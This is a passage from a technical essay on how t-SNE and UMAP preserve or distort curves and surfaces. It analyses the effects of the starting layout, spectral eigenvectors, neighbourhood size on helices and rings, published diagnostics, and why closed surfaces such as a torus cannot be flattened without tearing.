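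In *ActUp*, Draganov, Jørgensen and colleagues (2023) extended the Swiss roll test to UMAP. Without a start from Laplacian eigenmaps, t-SNE, UMAP and their own hybrid of the two all failed to unroll the sheet, whether they normalized the similarities, as in t-SNE, or not, as in UMAP. With the eigenmaps start, one of their t-SNE variants kept the structure of the roll cleanly. They conclude that UMAP's success at manifold learning, at least on this data set, comes largely from its start. They say they are not claiming that the two methods can't learn manifolds, and one synthetic sheet would be weak evidence for that claim.

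UMAP's circle may have torn as well as tangled because its random start is spread so widely. According to the documentation of uwot, an implementation of UMAP in R, UMAP's random start spreads the points evenly between −10 and 10 along each axis, while t-SNE's is a Gaussian cloud with a standard deviation of 0.0001. In UMAP's square, two neighbours begin about 10 units apart on average, where the pull between them is only a fifth of its peak, so arcs can form in different corners and never meet. In t-SNE's cloud, all the points start in nearly the same spot, so arcs overlap from the beginning and a knot is more likely than a tear.

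t-SNE can still tear a circle from a random start. Li and Mossel drew 1,000 points at random from a circle and ran van der Maaten's own Python program with default settings, except that they kept early exaggeration on for 500 of the 1,000 iterations instead of 100. After 10 iterations, neighbours were already gathering. The final map had most of the circle in order, but two ends remained unjoined.

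Thin sampling is unlikely to explain the open ends. The widest gap among 1,000 random points on a circle averages about 7.5 times the mean spacing, and at the default perplexity of 30 each point has dozens of effective neighbours, enough to bridge that gap. Li and Mossel acknowledge that the open ends may be disappointing, but reply that the map still captures most of the original structure very well and that tuning the parameters can easily close the loop. They kept the defaults so that they could use the same settings on spheres of higher dimension. Their reply is reasonable. A single cut breaks very few neighbour relations, so neighbour recall would still be high, and Kobak and Linderman's PCA start shows that closing the loop is at least possible. But tuning the parameters until the loop closes requires knowing beforehand that there is a loop.

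### What the smoothest eigenvectors draw

Laplacian eigenmaps avoid the tangle because they compute patterns that cover the whole neighbour graph at once, rather than assembling the picture from small arcs. These patterns are easy to work out for a ring.

Take $n$ points in a ring, each with a link of weight 1 to the point on either side. Give point $j$ the value $v_j$. The graph Laplacian $L$ turns these values into

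$$(Lv)_j = 2v_j - v_{j-1} - v_{j+1},$$

which measures how much each value differs from those beside it. An eigenvector is a pattern that $L$ only rescales. Try a wave that goes up and down $k$ times around the ring, $v_j = \cos(2\pi kj/n)$. Since $\cos(a-b) + \cos(a+b) = 2\cos a\cos b$, the two neighbours add up to $2\cos(2\pi k/n)\,v_j$, and so

$$(Lv)_j = \left(2 - 2\cos\frac{2\pi k}{n}\right)v_j.$$

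The wave is an eigenvector, and the number in brackets is its eigenvalue. The sine wave $\sin(2\pi kj/n)$ is also an eigenvector, with the same eigenvalue. For $k = 0$ the pattern is constant and the eigenvalue is zero, so the method discards it. The next smallest eigenvalue, at $k = 1$, has two eigenvectors, $\cos(2\pi j/n)$ and $\sin(2\pi j/n)$. Using them as the two coordinates of point $j$ puts it at angle $2\pi j/n$ on a circle, so every point is in its right place without an optimization that could get stuck.

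Links to more distant neighbours change the eigenvalues but not the wave-shaped eigenvectors, as long as the weight of a link depends only on the distance between its ends along the ring. So on an evenly sampled circle, the number of neighbours hardly affects the starting layout unless it is so large that the graph links nearly every point to every other.

Now remove the link between point $n$ and point 1, which turns the ring into an open chain. The two end points have only one neighbour each. The waves that satisfy this condition are flat at both ends:

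$$v_j = \cos(k\theta_j), \qquad \theta_j = \frac{\pi(j - \tfrac12)}{n},$$

with eigenvalue $2 - 2\cos(\pi k/n)$. Here the patterns come one at a time, because the sine waves no longer fit. The smoothest is $\cos\theta$, which runs from one end of the chain to the other. The next is $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$, which depends on the first and adds no new information about position. Plotted against each other they draw a parabola, with the two ends of the chain high up on opposite sides and the middle at the bottom.

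Removing one link out of $n$ thus changes the layout from a circle to a parabola, whereas t-SNE's cost function barely changes when one link out of a thousand is broken. The second eigenvalue above zero is about four times the first on a long chain, but the two are equal on an evenly sampled ring. Noise and uneven sampling will shift both ratios, but one can still use the ratio to check whether a neighbour graph is closed without drawing a map.

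Shapes with some width bring a complication. Chen and Meilă (2019), in *Selecting the independent coordinates of manifolds with large aspect ratios*, work through a flat strip with a long side $W$ and a short side $H$. Its smooth patterns are products of cosines, one along each side,

$$\cos(\pi r\,w/W)\,\cos(\pi s\,h/H), \quad \text{with eigenvalue } \pi^2\,(r^2/W^2 + s^2/H^2),$$

where $w$ and $h$ give the position along and across the strip, and the whole numbers $r$ and $s$ count the half waves in each direction. The smoothest pattern is a half wave along the length. A good map would use the half wave across the width as its second coordinate. But if the strip is more than twice as long as it is wide, a full wave along the length has a smaller eigenvalue and takes second place. Both coordinates then follow the same direction, and the strip collapses onto the same parabola as the open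 chain. On a strip ten times as long as it is wide, the first pattern to vary across the width is only about the tenth in line.

An unrolled Swiss roll is usually a strip of this kind, so its starting layout from eigenmaps can be a curve with no width. The points are in the right order along the curve, but t-SNE or UMAP then has to restore the width. The same repetition does no harm for a closed band, such as a ribbon with its ends joined, because a loop needs two coordinates to show a single direction. The first two eigenmaps coordinates both describe the loop as long as the band's circumference is more than twice its width.

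### Early exaggeration as a spectral method

Methods that use eigenvectors in this way are called spectral. The early exaggeration phase of t-SNE is close to a spectral method, which raises the question of why t-SNE needs a good starting layout at all.

While the whole drawing is much smaller than one unit across, every similarity $w_{ij}$ is practically 1, and the pull on a point is simply proportional to its distance from its neighbours. Linderman and Steinerberger take the limit of very strong exaggeration $\alpha$ and very small steps $h$, with the product $\alpha h$ fixed. The push drops out, and one step of t-SNE becomes

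$$y_i(t+1) = y_i(t) + \alpha h\sum_{j \ne i} p_{ij}\,\big(y_j(t) - y_i(t)\big).$$

Each point moves towards the weighted average of its neighbours. On a ring, the waves from the previous derivation are also eigenvectors of this averaging, so each step multiplies every wave by its own constant. The smoother the wave, the closer its constant is to 1. A random start is a mixture of all the waves. Repeated averaging removes the jagged ones first, and if it continues long enough, the last ones left are the cosine and sine with $k = 1$, which draw the circle. Böhm and colleagues also use the fact that the leading eigenvectors shrink slowest to explain why strongly exaggerated t-SNE resembles Laplacian eigenmaps. Li and Mossel credit Cai and Ma (2022) with the formal proof that strongly exaggerated t-SNE behaves like spectral clustering.

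Linderman and Steinerberger's theorem concerns well-separated clusters, not curves, but they also tried strong exaggeration on their two failed examples. They set $\alpha$ to 20 times the number of points for the line, with $h = 0.05$, and to the number of points for the Swiss roll, with $h = 1$. Starting from random positions, the line now came out as a line. The Swiss roll also contracted to a line, with its points in the correct order, as expected from the strip calculation.

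The default exaggeration is much weaker, and a rough calculation shows why it leaves a large circle in a knot. Suppose each step moves every point all the way to the weighted average of its neighbours. This is what the default step size in openTSNE's *API Reference*, the number of points divided by the exaggeration factor, amounts to before momentum speeds things up. At perplexity 30, the weights have a standard deviation of about 7.5 points along the ring, and one step multiplies wave $k$ by roughly

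$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2\pi \cdot 7.5\,k}{n}\right)^2\right).$$

With 7,000 points and 250 steps, the wave with $k = 2$ loses less than 2% of its strength relative to the wave with $k = 1$, and the wave with $k = 10$ loses only about 40%, so the layout is still a scribble with many crossings. With 1,000 points, the same 250 steps remove more than half of $k = 2$ and almost nine tenths of $k = 3$, so a small circle has a far better chance of closing. The number of steps needed grows with the square of the number of points. Momentum of 0.8 would make the process about five times as fast, which is still far too slow for 7,000 points.

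The push also ends the averaging early. At an exaggeration factor of 12, it inflates a small drawing by about a twelfth per step, so a layout that starts with a spread of 0.0001 reaches a spread of 1 after roughly 115 steps, or sooner with momentum. From then on the pull is no longer proportional to distance, so averaging no longer describes the motion, and any remaining crossings start to become fixed. Linderman and Steinerberger's settings avoid this because the averaging speed depends on the product $\alpha h$, while the inflation speed depends on $h$ alone. They left open whether t-SNE's default settings act as a spectral method during early exaggeration. For a large ring, the calculation suggests that they do at first, but stop doing so much too soon.

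A PCA or eigenmaps start makes the wait unnecessary, since it contains the $k = 1$ waves and almost nothing else. If it places the points evenly on a ring in the right order, the ring keeps its shape and can only grow or shrink. The pulls on each point from its two sides are mirror images of each other, and so are the pushes, so the total force points straight towards or away from the centre.

### What a ring from a PCA start is worth

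Kobak and Linderman argued that both methods should use an informative start by default, and most software now does. scikit-learn's *TSNE* has defaulted to PCA since version 1.2, but it can't use PCA when users supply distances instead of coordinates. openTSNE also defaults to PCA, and uses a spectral start when it can't compute PCA. umap-learn, the Python package for UMAP, defaults to a spectral start and also accepts a random start, PCA or the user's own positions. uwot also defaults to a spectral start, but switches to PCA if the neighbour graph is in several pieces. NVIDIA's *TSNE*, which runs on graphics cards, still starts at random by default. A paper that reports "t-SNE with default settings" may therefore describe either of Kobak and Linderman's two t-SNE runs, depending on the package and its version.

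Starting from PCA makes the map more accurate, but it also makes a ring in the map weaker evidence for a ring in the data. openTSNE's guide *Preserving global structure* describes the PCA start as a way to "inject" global structure into the map. If a PCA plot of the data already shows a circle, t-SNE begins with that circle, which will tend to stay because of the symmetry argument above. A circle in the t-SNE map then adds little beyond showing that the neighbour graph did not conflict with the PCA picture enough for the forces to pull the ring apart, so presenting the two plots as independent confirmation counts most of the evidence twice.

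A ring that PCA gets wrong makes the danger concrete. Consider the closed curve

$$(\cos t,\ \sin t,\ 2\cos 3t,\ 2\sin 3t), \qquad 0 \le t < 2\pi.$$

The curve is a single loop in four dimensions that never touches itself. Its last two coordinates vary more than the first two, so PCA keeps the last two and draws a circle that the curve goes around three times. Each position on the circle holds three points from different thirds of the loop. If t-SNE starts from this layout, those three points begin in the same place, and because the forces on them are symmetric, only noise can start to separate them. The final map may be a clean ring with its points in the wrong order. Laplacian eigenmaps would put the points in the right order, because they use a neighbour graph that links each point only to others nearby on the loop. In this case, a disagreement between the two starting layouts is a useful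 warning.

Spectral starts can also mislead. UMAP computes its default start from the same neighbour graph that it then lays out, so a ring that appears in both Laplacian eigenmaps and UMAP comes from one graph. If a false link in that graph closes an open curve, both layouts will show a loop. Linderman and Steinerberger warned early on, in the case of clusters, of the danger of using a spectral method and t-SNE as a "dual verification".

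Random starts are the more independent test because they contain no ring for the algorithm to copy. If several of them produce the same ring in the same order, attraction between neighbours has assembled it from local links each time, which is good evidence that the neighbour graph is closed. Knots or open ends are almost no evidence either way, since 7,000 points on a nearly perfect circle also produced them. NVIDIA advises its users to compare maps from different random seeds, and scikit-learn reports the final value of the loss function, so users can check whether the ring from a PCA start has a lower loss than the tangles. A much lower loss would favour the ring, but a small difference would not settle whether the loop is closed, because a single tear adds so little to the loss.

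## How neighbourhood size breaks curves and merges turns

Even with a good starting layout, t-SNE and UMAP depend on the neighbour graph, and perplexity (in t-SNE) or n_neighbors (in UMAP) sets how far its links reach. A curve breaks easily when too few neighbours leave it with few links. With too many neighbours, links connect separate stretches of the curve and pull them together. The range that avoids both problems is wide for a plain circle but can be very narrow for a tightly wound helix.

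### Too few neighbours

The trefoil is the simplest knot, a closed curve that passes over and under itself. Because the curve forms a single loop, a plain ring is a correct map of it. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) ran t-SNE on a trefoil five times at perplexity 2. Two runs produced a ring, and the other three broke the curve, each in a different way. At perplexity 50, all five runs produced the same picture, apart from rotations and flips.

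The curve probably broke at perplexity 2 because t-SNE untangled it too slowly, not because information was missing. If the points are evenly spaced, t-SNE receives a closed loop in every run, as on the twelve-point clock, and only the random start differs. The neighbour averaging of early exaggeration extends about twelve points along a long, evenly sampled curve at perplexity 50, but only one point at perplexity 2. Its speed is proportional to the square of that distance, so it untangles the curve roughly 150 times more slowly at perplexity 2. The five matching maps at perplexity 50 show that the optimization has become easy, but not that the layout is right, since a wrong layout can be just as repeatable.

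If the points fall on the curve at random, a small neighbourhood can also break the graph itself. Suppose each point on a circle links to its $k$ nearest neighbours. A gap cuts the graph when the points on both of its edges find all $k$ neighbours on their own side. For any one gap, the probability of this works out at

$$2^{1-k}\,\Pr(B \ge k),$$

where $B$ is the number of successes in $2k - 1$ independent trials that each succeed with probability $1/3$. With 1,000 random points, the expected number of cuts falls very quickly as $k$ grows:

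| Neighbours per point | Expected cuts in the graph |
|---|---|
| 3 | 52 |
| 5 | 9 |
| 10 | 0.13 |
| 15 | 0.002 |

One cut turns the ring into a C, and further cuts leave separate pieces. By this count, UMAP's default of 15 neighbours is enough to avoid cuts, and so are the 90 that t-SNE uses at perplexity 30.

An unbroken graph can still produce a distorted map. Damrich and colleagues report that artefacts of t-SNE and UMAP led to some poor hole detection scores even without noise. A single stray bend can lower the score $s_1$ if it brings two stretches of a ring close together, because persistent homology then finds two loops where there should be one. Their eyeglasses curve is vulnerable because its two bars are already close, 0.7 apart. With 1,000 points on the curve, a point on one bar has roughly a hundred neighbours along its own stretch that are closer than the other bar. The graph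 therefore has no shortcut between the bars at 15 neighbours, but it has a great many at the benchmark's largest settings.

### Too many neighbours

Larger neighbourhoods can merge separate rings. When Wattenberg and colleagues mapped two interlocked rings, low perplexities gave two completely separate loops, and high perplexities gave connected ones. They suggest looking at several perplexities to get the most complete view. The separate loops are more faithful to the shape, though, because they preserve the two pieces and the single loop in each. A flat drawing can't show the interlocking, since two closed curves in a plane either cross or don't. The connected picture does convey that the rings are near each other in space, but it does so by merging them.

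The changeover is easy to locate for the linked circles in the benchmark of Damrich and colleagues. If two circles of radius 1 lie in perpendicular planes and each passes through the other's centre, every point on one is exactly 1 away from the nearest point on the other. With 500 points per circle, a point has 83 neighbours on each side within that distance. Its first 166 neighbours are therefore on its own circle, which is enough for any perplexity up to about 55. Above that, points all around both circles start to link to the other circle at once, and the point at the other circle's centre is equally far from all 500 points on that circle.

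### A helix with ten turns

A helix can merge with itself in the same way, and far sooner. Take 1,000 evenly spaced points on ten turns of

$$(\cos t,\ \sin t,\ 0.1t), \qquad 0 \le t \le 20\pi.$$

Each turn has 100 points, 0.063 apart along the curve. The squared straight-line distance between two points whose values of $t$ differ by $\varphi$ is

$$d^2 = 2 - 2\cos\varphi + 0.01\,\varphi^2.$$

This gives a distance of 0.621 between points ten steps apart along the curve. Points exactly one turn apart are separated by 0.628, and points one step short of a full turn apart are slightly closer, at 0.625. So a point's 20 nearest neighbours are the ten on either side of it along the curve, and the 21st is on the turn above or below.

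UMAP's default of 15 neighbours links each point only to others nearby along the curve, so the graph is a simple open chain. The default spectral initialisation lays this chain out as a parabola, and the final map should be one bent strand with its points in order, which is the correct topology.

At t-SNE's default perplexity of 30, about 35 of a point's 90 neighbours are on its own turn and about 55 are on the two adjacent turns. Counting neighbours overstates the damage, however, because t-SNE gives distant neighbours very little weight. To find the share of the pull that crosses between turns, one has to solve for the width $\sigma_i$ of the bell curve at each perplexity and add up the probabilities:

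| Perplexity | Share of a point's pull that goes to other turns |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2% |
| 20 | 7% |
| 30 | 15% |
| 50 | 30% |

Cutting the strand once breaks only about one link in a thousand, whereas pulling all the turns apart would stretch links that carry 15% of the total attraction. Standard t-SNE should therefore keep adjacent turns side by side. Because links run both along the strand and between turns, the graph is shaped like a tube, about 6.3 around and 6.3 high. A tube can lie flat without tearing only as a ring-shaped band, with one end around the hole and the other at the outer edge. The helix would wind around this band as a tight spiral, and a viewer would see a loop that the helix doesn't have.

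t-SNE may well not find that layout. The helix varies most along its axis, so a PCA start shows it from the side, with the front and back of the tube on top of each other. From there, a flattened tube or a sheet of parallel strands seems at least as likely as a band. All three would merge the turns.

UMAP's map should change more abruptly than t-SNE's as the neighbourhood size increases. With n_neighbors at 50, 26 of a point's neighbours are on other turns, and the weakness of those links has little effect on UMAP's map.

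Both defaults give different results with more data. With 5,000 points on the same ten turns, a point's 100 nearest neighbours are the ones next to it along the curve, so even t-SNE's 90 include none from another turn. The pitch also matters. For two points separated by an angle $\varphi$ on a helix $(\cos t, \sin t, ct)$, the derivative of the squared distance with respect to $\varphi$ is $2\sin\varphi + 2c^2\varphi$, which can only be negative if $c$ is below about 0.47. On any steeper helix, straight-line distance always grows with distance along the curve, so no neighbourhood size can link a point to the next turn without also linking it to the points in between.

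### What published helix tests can confirm

Das and Pal (2020), in *Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction for Data Visualization*, mapped a helix with 2,000 points on about four and a half turns. At perplexity 20, t-SNE did not unfold the curve properly. This result can't support the prediction of merged turns, because their helix has $c = 1$. Its turns are 6.3 apart, ten times as far as in the calculation, and the curve is too steep for any false links.

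The starting layout is a more likely cause. Das and Pal left the other t-SNE settings at the defaults of scikit-learn 0.19.2, which started t-SNE from random positions; PCA became the default start in a later version. At perplexity 20, each point's 60 neighbours extend only 0.6 units to either side along a curve 40 units long, so crossings can easily form and stay. Das and Pal also set a strict standard, which was a nearly straight line. Only their own method, which fits local linear rules to distances along the data, drew one. A curved but unbroken strand would have failed that standard even though it preserved the topology perfectly. For their own method, they also kept the run with the lowest training error out of ten.

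Another published helix, from a 2026 paper on a variant of t-SNE, has turns 2.2 apart and uneven sampling. Neither test used a spacing close to 0.63, so the calculated merging of turns at default settings still needs to be tested by experiment. This would take little effort, because the R package *cardinalR* (Gamage, Cook and colleagues, 2025) generates helical spirals, trefoils and Swiss rolls of any sample size for testing methods like these. A good test would keep the helix fixed and vary the number of points and the perplexity one at a time.

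### Uneven sampling

Real data rarely cover a curve evenly, and both algorithms partly remove the unevenness by design. t-SNE adapts the width of its bell curves to the local density of the data but uses the same similarity curve everywhere in the map. It therefore tends to space points equally, so the length of a stretch of curve on the map depends on how many points it holds rather than its true length. UMAP's local distance scales have a similar effect.

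Wattenberg and colleagues ran t-SNE on two round clusters, one ten times as spread out as the other, and it drew them at about the same size. They also mapped two parallel lines of 75 points each, and both bowed slightly outwards. They attribute the bowing to the same effect, with t-SNE magnifying the middle of each line because it has less empty space around it than the ends.

Stretching alone does not break a curve. Breaks appear where the sampling density changes suddenly, or where a chance gap between points is long compared with the spacing beside it. At a sudden change in density, a point on the dense side has all its nearest neighbours on that side, while a point on the sparse side still has some across the boundary. These one-way links count for more in UMAP than in t-SNE. Where the density changes gradually, the bell curves widen with the spacing, so the graph is no more likely per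 point to break in the sparse part than in the dense part.

In *DR-SNE*, Kazanskii (2026) placed 5,000 points on the helix with turns 2.2 apart (four turns, $c = 0.35$) and made their density fall gradually by a factor of 20 from one end to the other. The first turn has about 2,780 points and the last about 290. If a map spaced all the points equally, the first turn would fill 56% of the strand and the last 6%, although each is a quarter of the curve in space. Kazanskii also added noise with a standard deviation of 0.025 to every coordinate. That is close to the spacing between points at the sparse end but about 15 times the spacing at the dense end, where a point's nearest neighbours form a small three-dimensional cloud that gives little information about the curve's direction.

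t-SNE and UMAP both broke this helix into several separate segments. Their trustworthiness was nonetheless 0.996 and 0.999, another sign of how little that score notices a tear.

Uneven sampling may have contributed, but the experiment can't isolate its effect because it has no evenly sampled helix for comparison. t-SNE also started from random positions. Kazanskii chose each method's settings by how well the map preserved relative crowding, the property his own method, DR-SNE, optimizes. Any setting that passed a minimum level of trustworthiness was eligible, and the candidates for n_neighbors began at 3. A graph with three neighbours per point would break in about 260 places on a noiseless curve with 5,000 random points, however smoothly the density varied.

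The highest perplexity tested was 150. At perplexity 100 and above, t-SNE uses at least 300 neighbours per point. The last turn contains fewer than 300 points, so points there must have links to the previous turn. On the first turn, 300 neighbours cover only about a tenth of the way round, so no single perplexity gives neighbourhoods of the same length along an unevenly sampled curve.

DR-SNE also lost the overall organization of the helix, by Kazanskii's own account, although it scored 0.995 on preserving crowding, against 0.37 for UMAP. DensMAP, a version of UMAP with an extra term for local density, produced the most coherent map, using 15 neighbours. This suggests that 15 neighbours can be enough to hold the curve together, though a fair comparison would need ordinary UMAP at the same setting.

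### Is the neighbour graph to blame?

In Li and Zhang's *Understanding and Improving UMAP with Geometric and Topological Priors* (2026), standard UMAP mostly kept a trefoil curve connected but squeezed its branches together until some overlapped. It tore a Swiss roll into disconnected parts. Li and Zhang attribute both failures to the neighbour graph, because straight-line distance is an unreliable measure of which points belong together where a shape bends sharply. They argue that the layout stage is unlikely to be the main cause of either failure.

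Their remedy, JORC-UMAP, adjusts the weight of each link before UMAP draws the map. It compares the neighbourhoods at the two ends of the link by the least average distance $W_1$ over which one would have to move the weight of the first neighbourhood to turn it into the second. The curvature of a link of length $d$ is then

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{W_1}{d}.$$

Negative curvature means that the neighbourhoods of a link's two ends are further apart than the ends are, which is typical of a narrow bridge. JORC-UMAP strengthens such links if their ends share enough neighbours and nearly deletes them otherwise. It weakens links with positive curvature, which occur inside dense clumps.

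The pictures favour JORC-UMAP, but they come from the paper that introduces it and are weak evidence about the cause of the difference. JORC-UMAP starts from PCA, whereas UMAP starts from a spectral layout by default, so the two maps may differ in their starting positions as well as their graphs. The accuracy tables cover five image and text datasets, but not the trefoil or the Swiss roll. Li and Zhang also praise their map for keeping the overall shape of the trefoil, which is an awkward standard for a knot because a flat picture that looks like a trefoil has to cross itself at least three times. A plain ring would preserve the knot's loop better, even though it would look less like the knot.

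On an evenly sampled strand with only true neighbours, two linked points have matching neighbourhoods, offset by the length of the link. $W_1$ is then practically equal to $d$, so the curvature $\kappa$ is close to zero however sharply the strand bends in space. JORC-UMAP would leave such a graph almost unchanged. If its improvement on the trefoil came from the graph, the graph must have had another fault, such as links between strands or irregular sampling.

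JORC-UMAP would also fail to separate the turns of the ten-turn helix at 90 neighbours. So many parallel links run between adjacent turns that their neighbourhoods overlap heavily and look like shifted copies of each other, so the links would pass both of the method's tests as genuine connections within a sheet. The method is better suited to removing a few accidental bridges. Li and Zhang tested that case with three concentric rings joined by thin, noisy bridges. Standard UMAP broke the rings in places and kept some of the bridges. Strengthening links by curvature alone made the false bridges more prominent, but the check for shared neighbours suppressed them.

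That check can bring back the problem of too few neighbours, because it deletes links to prevent merges. On an S-shaped sheet, JORC-UMAP kept the sheet continuous when the required overlap between neighbourhoods was 0.15 or 0.2, but at 0.3 and 0.5 it deleted so many true links that the sheet broke up.

### Do the algorithms act as continuous maps?

All these cases rest on the assumption that a small change in the data makes a small change in the map. Liu, Ma and Zhong (2025), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, argue that this assumption is wrong and that describing t-SNE and UMAP as manifold learning is therefore inaccurate. PCA has a formula that maps any possible data point, whereas t-SNE and UMAP place only the points in the sample, all at once, so the continuity of these two methods is undefined until someone specifies how they would place a new point.

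Liu and colleagues define it by a leave-one-out construction. Keep the finished map frozen, add one new data point $x$, and let only its map position $y$ vary. Let $L(y; x)$ be the part of the cost that depends on $y$. The new point goes where this cost is lowest:

$$f(x) = \arg\min_y L(y; x).$$

Moving $x$ smoothly through the data space and watching $f(x)$ reveals any jumps.

The construction works only if adding one point barely moves the others. Liu and colleagues tested this by adding a point, running t-SNE again and comparing the two maps. For a Swiss roll, the overall displacement was 7.4% of the map's size with 1,000 points and 3.3% with 5,000. But each second run started from the first map, so the test measures only stability around one finished layout and doesn't cover the differences between random starts that broke the trefoil.

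Liu and colleagues then sampled 500 points from two overlapping round clouds and moved an extra point in a straight line from the centre of one to the centre of the other. Between 47% and 48% of the way along, its position on the map jumped from one cluster to the other. They call this an overconfidence-inducing discontinuity, because points that lie between two groups look like clear members of one.

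The jump follows from the way t-SNE's pull weakens with distance. Put two distant islands at $-\theta$ and $\theta$ on a line, and a point at $u$ between them that is equally similar to both. At long range the pull is proportional to one over the distance, so the net pull towards the right-hand island is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\theta - u} - \frac{1}{\theta + u} \approx \frac{2u}{\theta^2}.$$

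The midpoint is an unstable equilibrium, because once the point drifts to one side, the nearer island pulls harder. In Laplacian eigenmaps, the springs pull in proportion to distance, so the same sum gives $(\theta - u) - (\theta + u) = -2u$, and the point returns to the middle. Liu and colleagues prove a fuller version for t-SNE with two balanced, well-separated groups. The same instability plausibly makes tears in curves hard to repair, since points near a gap are pulled to one side instead of staying in the middle as a bridge.

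Their other type, the fracture-inducing discontinuity, comes from small perplexities. At perplexity 5 on the same two clouds, the cost $L(y; x)$ had many small valleys. When a data point moved at constant speed, its position on the map jumped irregularly, and points caught in the valleys formed small clusters that were not in the data. An 800-point Swiss roll broke up in the same way at low perplexity but kept its structure at a higher one.

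Raising the perplexity does not always fix tears, though. A 1,000-point Swiss roll split into two large pieces at perplexity 150, where each point uses up to 450 neighbours. Liu and colleagues classify the split as the overconfidence type. Large neighbourhoods can therefore tear a shape as well as merge its parts, perhaps because the placement of points between two heavily linked regions is unstable, as it is for the point between two islands.

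A score is proposed for each type that needs no knowledge of the true shape. The perturbation score is the farthest a point's map position moves when the data point is shifted a moderate distance forwards and backwards along each of the three main PCA directions. On the Swiss roll that split in two, the points along the split had high scores. Two of the three rival diagnostics rated most of the map as unreliable, and the third, which resamples the data, also flagged the ends of the roll. On a set of image data, computing the exact score took 35 seconds per point, and approximations with a preliminary selection of points cut this to about half a second.

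The singularity score measures how strongly a point's map position responds to an infinitesimal change in the data. It is one over the smallest curvature of the cost around that position, $1/\lambda_{\min}(H_i)$, where $H_i$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the cost with respect to the position of point $i$. The score is high when the cost is nearly flat in some direction, because a tiny change in the data can then move the point a long way. To choose a perplexity, Liu and colleagues average the highest 5% of these scores at each setting and look for the elbow, the value after which the average stops falling steeply. For 421 mouse stem cells the elbow was at 25, and the map there kept the order of neighbour distances better than the map at perplexity 3, the value a rival method gave.

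For a curve, the elbow is a sensible lower limit on perplexity, but it doesn't prevent turns from merging. PCA is continuous, yet it flattens a tight helix into a ring when it projects the helix along its axis. Similarly, a t-SNE map could lay the ten turns of a helix side by side, respond smoothly to every small change in the data and score well throughout. Liu and colleagues warn against raising the perplexity too far because clusters may merge, but neither score shows when that happens.

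Their broader claim also goes further than their evidence on curves. The known shapes in their simulations are clouds and Swiss rolls, none of which is a closed curve. Starting from PCA, t-SNE mapped a clean circle to an intact ring, and a data point moving along that circle need not jump in the map. The continuity of a map therefore depends on the shape, the sampling and the settings, and has to be checked case by case.

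## Why a torus or sphere cannot survive intact in a flat map

Spheres and tori are closed surfaces, meaning that they are finite in size and have no edge. Every continuous map from a closed surface to the plane sends at least two different points to the same place. *CHARM* gives this as a reason to attach a separate record of a surface's holes to any flat picture of it. A flat map of a sphere or torus therefore has to tear the surface, fold it or merge distant parts of it. The circle that t-SNE tied in a knot had a correct flat map that the algorithm did not find, but no algorithm can find one for a torus because none exists.

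### Two arguments from topology

By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, any continuous map $f$ from the sphere to the plane sends some pair of exactly opposite points to the same spot, so $f(x) = f(-x)$ for some $x$.

To see why, suppose that a map kept every opposite pair apart. For each point $x$, the arrow on the page from $f(-x)$ to $f(x)$ would then have a nonzero length and a direction, and swapping $x$ with $-x$ would reverse it. Halfway through a trip around the equator, the arrow points opposite to its starting direction, so it has made a whole number of turns plus a half. The second half of the trip repeats the same turning, so the total number of turns is odd. If the path slides north until it shrinks to the pole, this number stays odd, because a whole number can't change gradually. But at the pole the arrow stays fixed and makes zero turns, which is not an odd number, so the supposed map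 can't exist.

This argument doesn't carry over to the torus. Looking straight down on a doughnut sends the point $(x, y, z)$ to $(x, y)$, which keeps every point apart from its opposite, $(-x, -y, -z)$. The two could only coincide on the central axis, and the axis runs through the hole. The view from above still has collisions, but between other pairs, namely $(x, y, z)$ and $(x, y, -z)$. Two more general facts show that every continuous flat map of a torus has some collision:

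- A torus is compact (closed and bounded), and a continuous map preserves this. The picture on the page therefore has a point $P$ that is at least as far from the centre of the page as any other.
- Around every point of a torus there is a patch that looks like a disc without its rim. By a theorem called invariance of domain, a continuous one-to-one map into the plane sends such a patch to a region that contains a small disc around each of its points.

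If the map had no collisions, the second fact would apply at $P$, and the picture would contain a small disc around $P$. Part of that disc is further from the centre than $P$, which contradicts the choice of $P$. The argument uses nothing specific to the torus, so it also covers the sphere and every other closed surface. It does not apply to a flat sheet, because points on the sheet's edge have only half a disc around them, and the outermost point of the picture can be an edge point.

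t-SNE and UMAP place a finite number of points, and any finite number of points can fit on a page without touching. The theorems limit them all the same. Take the leave-one-out construction of Liu and colleagues, which says where a finished map would put a new data point. If that position varies continuously over a whole sphere, two opposite points share a spot. If it doesn't, it jumps somewhere, and close neighbours on either side of the jump end up apart. More data can't remove the problem.

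A tear in a map does not prove that the surface was closed. Li and Zhang saw UMAP tear a Swiss roll, which has an edge and could be unrolled flat without tearing.

### The price of opening a surface

A torus can lie flat after one or two cuts. An evenly spaced 32 by 32 grid on a torus, with each point linked to its four neighbors, has 1,024 points and 2,048 links. A cut around the tube breaks 32 links and turns the torus into an open cylinder, which fits on the page as a ring-shaped band. A second cut along the cylinder breaks another 32 links and opens it into a square.

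| Shape and cut | Links broken | Share of links | Share of t-SNE's pull at perplexity 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of 1,000 points, one cut | 1 of 1,000 | 0.1% | about 0.6% |
| Torus grid, one cut (band) | 32 of 2,048 | 1.6% | about 3.5% |
| Torus grid, two cuts (square) | 64 of 2,048 | 3.1% | about 7% |

The last column is higher because at perplexity 30 each point also attracts points beyond its nearest neighbors, and those longer links are more likely to cross a cut. On a square torus grid with $n$ points, the two cuts break $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the nearest links, while on a ring with $n$ points, one cut breaks $1/n$ of them. With 10,000 points, that is 1% for the torus and 0.01% for the ring.

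So opening a torus breaks about thirty times as many links as opening a ring, but t-SNE should still do it. With the perplexity set to 4, each grid point divides its probability equally among its four neighbours, and we can estimate the loss for whole layouts. Cutting the torus open into a square gives a loss of about 1.7. Pressing it flat in both directions breaks no links but stacks it four layers deep, and gives about 2.8. Putting every point on one spot gives 5.5. Tearing adds little loss because it affects only the few pairs along the cuts. Folding places every point beside points that aren't its neighbours, which adds loss for nearly every pair, and a larger sample doesn't reduce that.

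In the opening clock example, the torn layout was a mistake because the ring had a lower loss. For a torus, a torn layout may be the best any flat map can do. It is harder to predict which layout UMAP will favor. UMAP's repulsion is so weak in large samples that overlaps add less to its loss, which makes folds and merges more competitive with tears.

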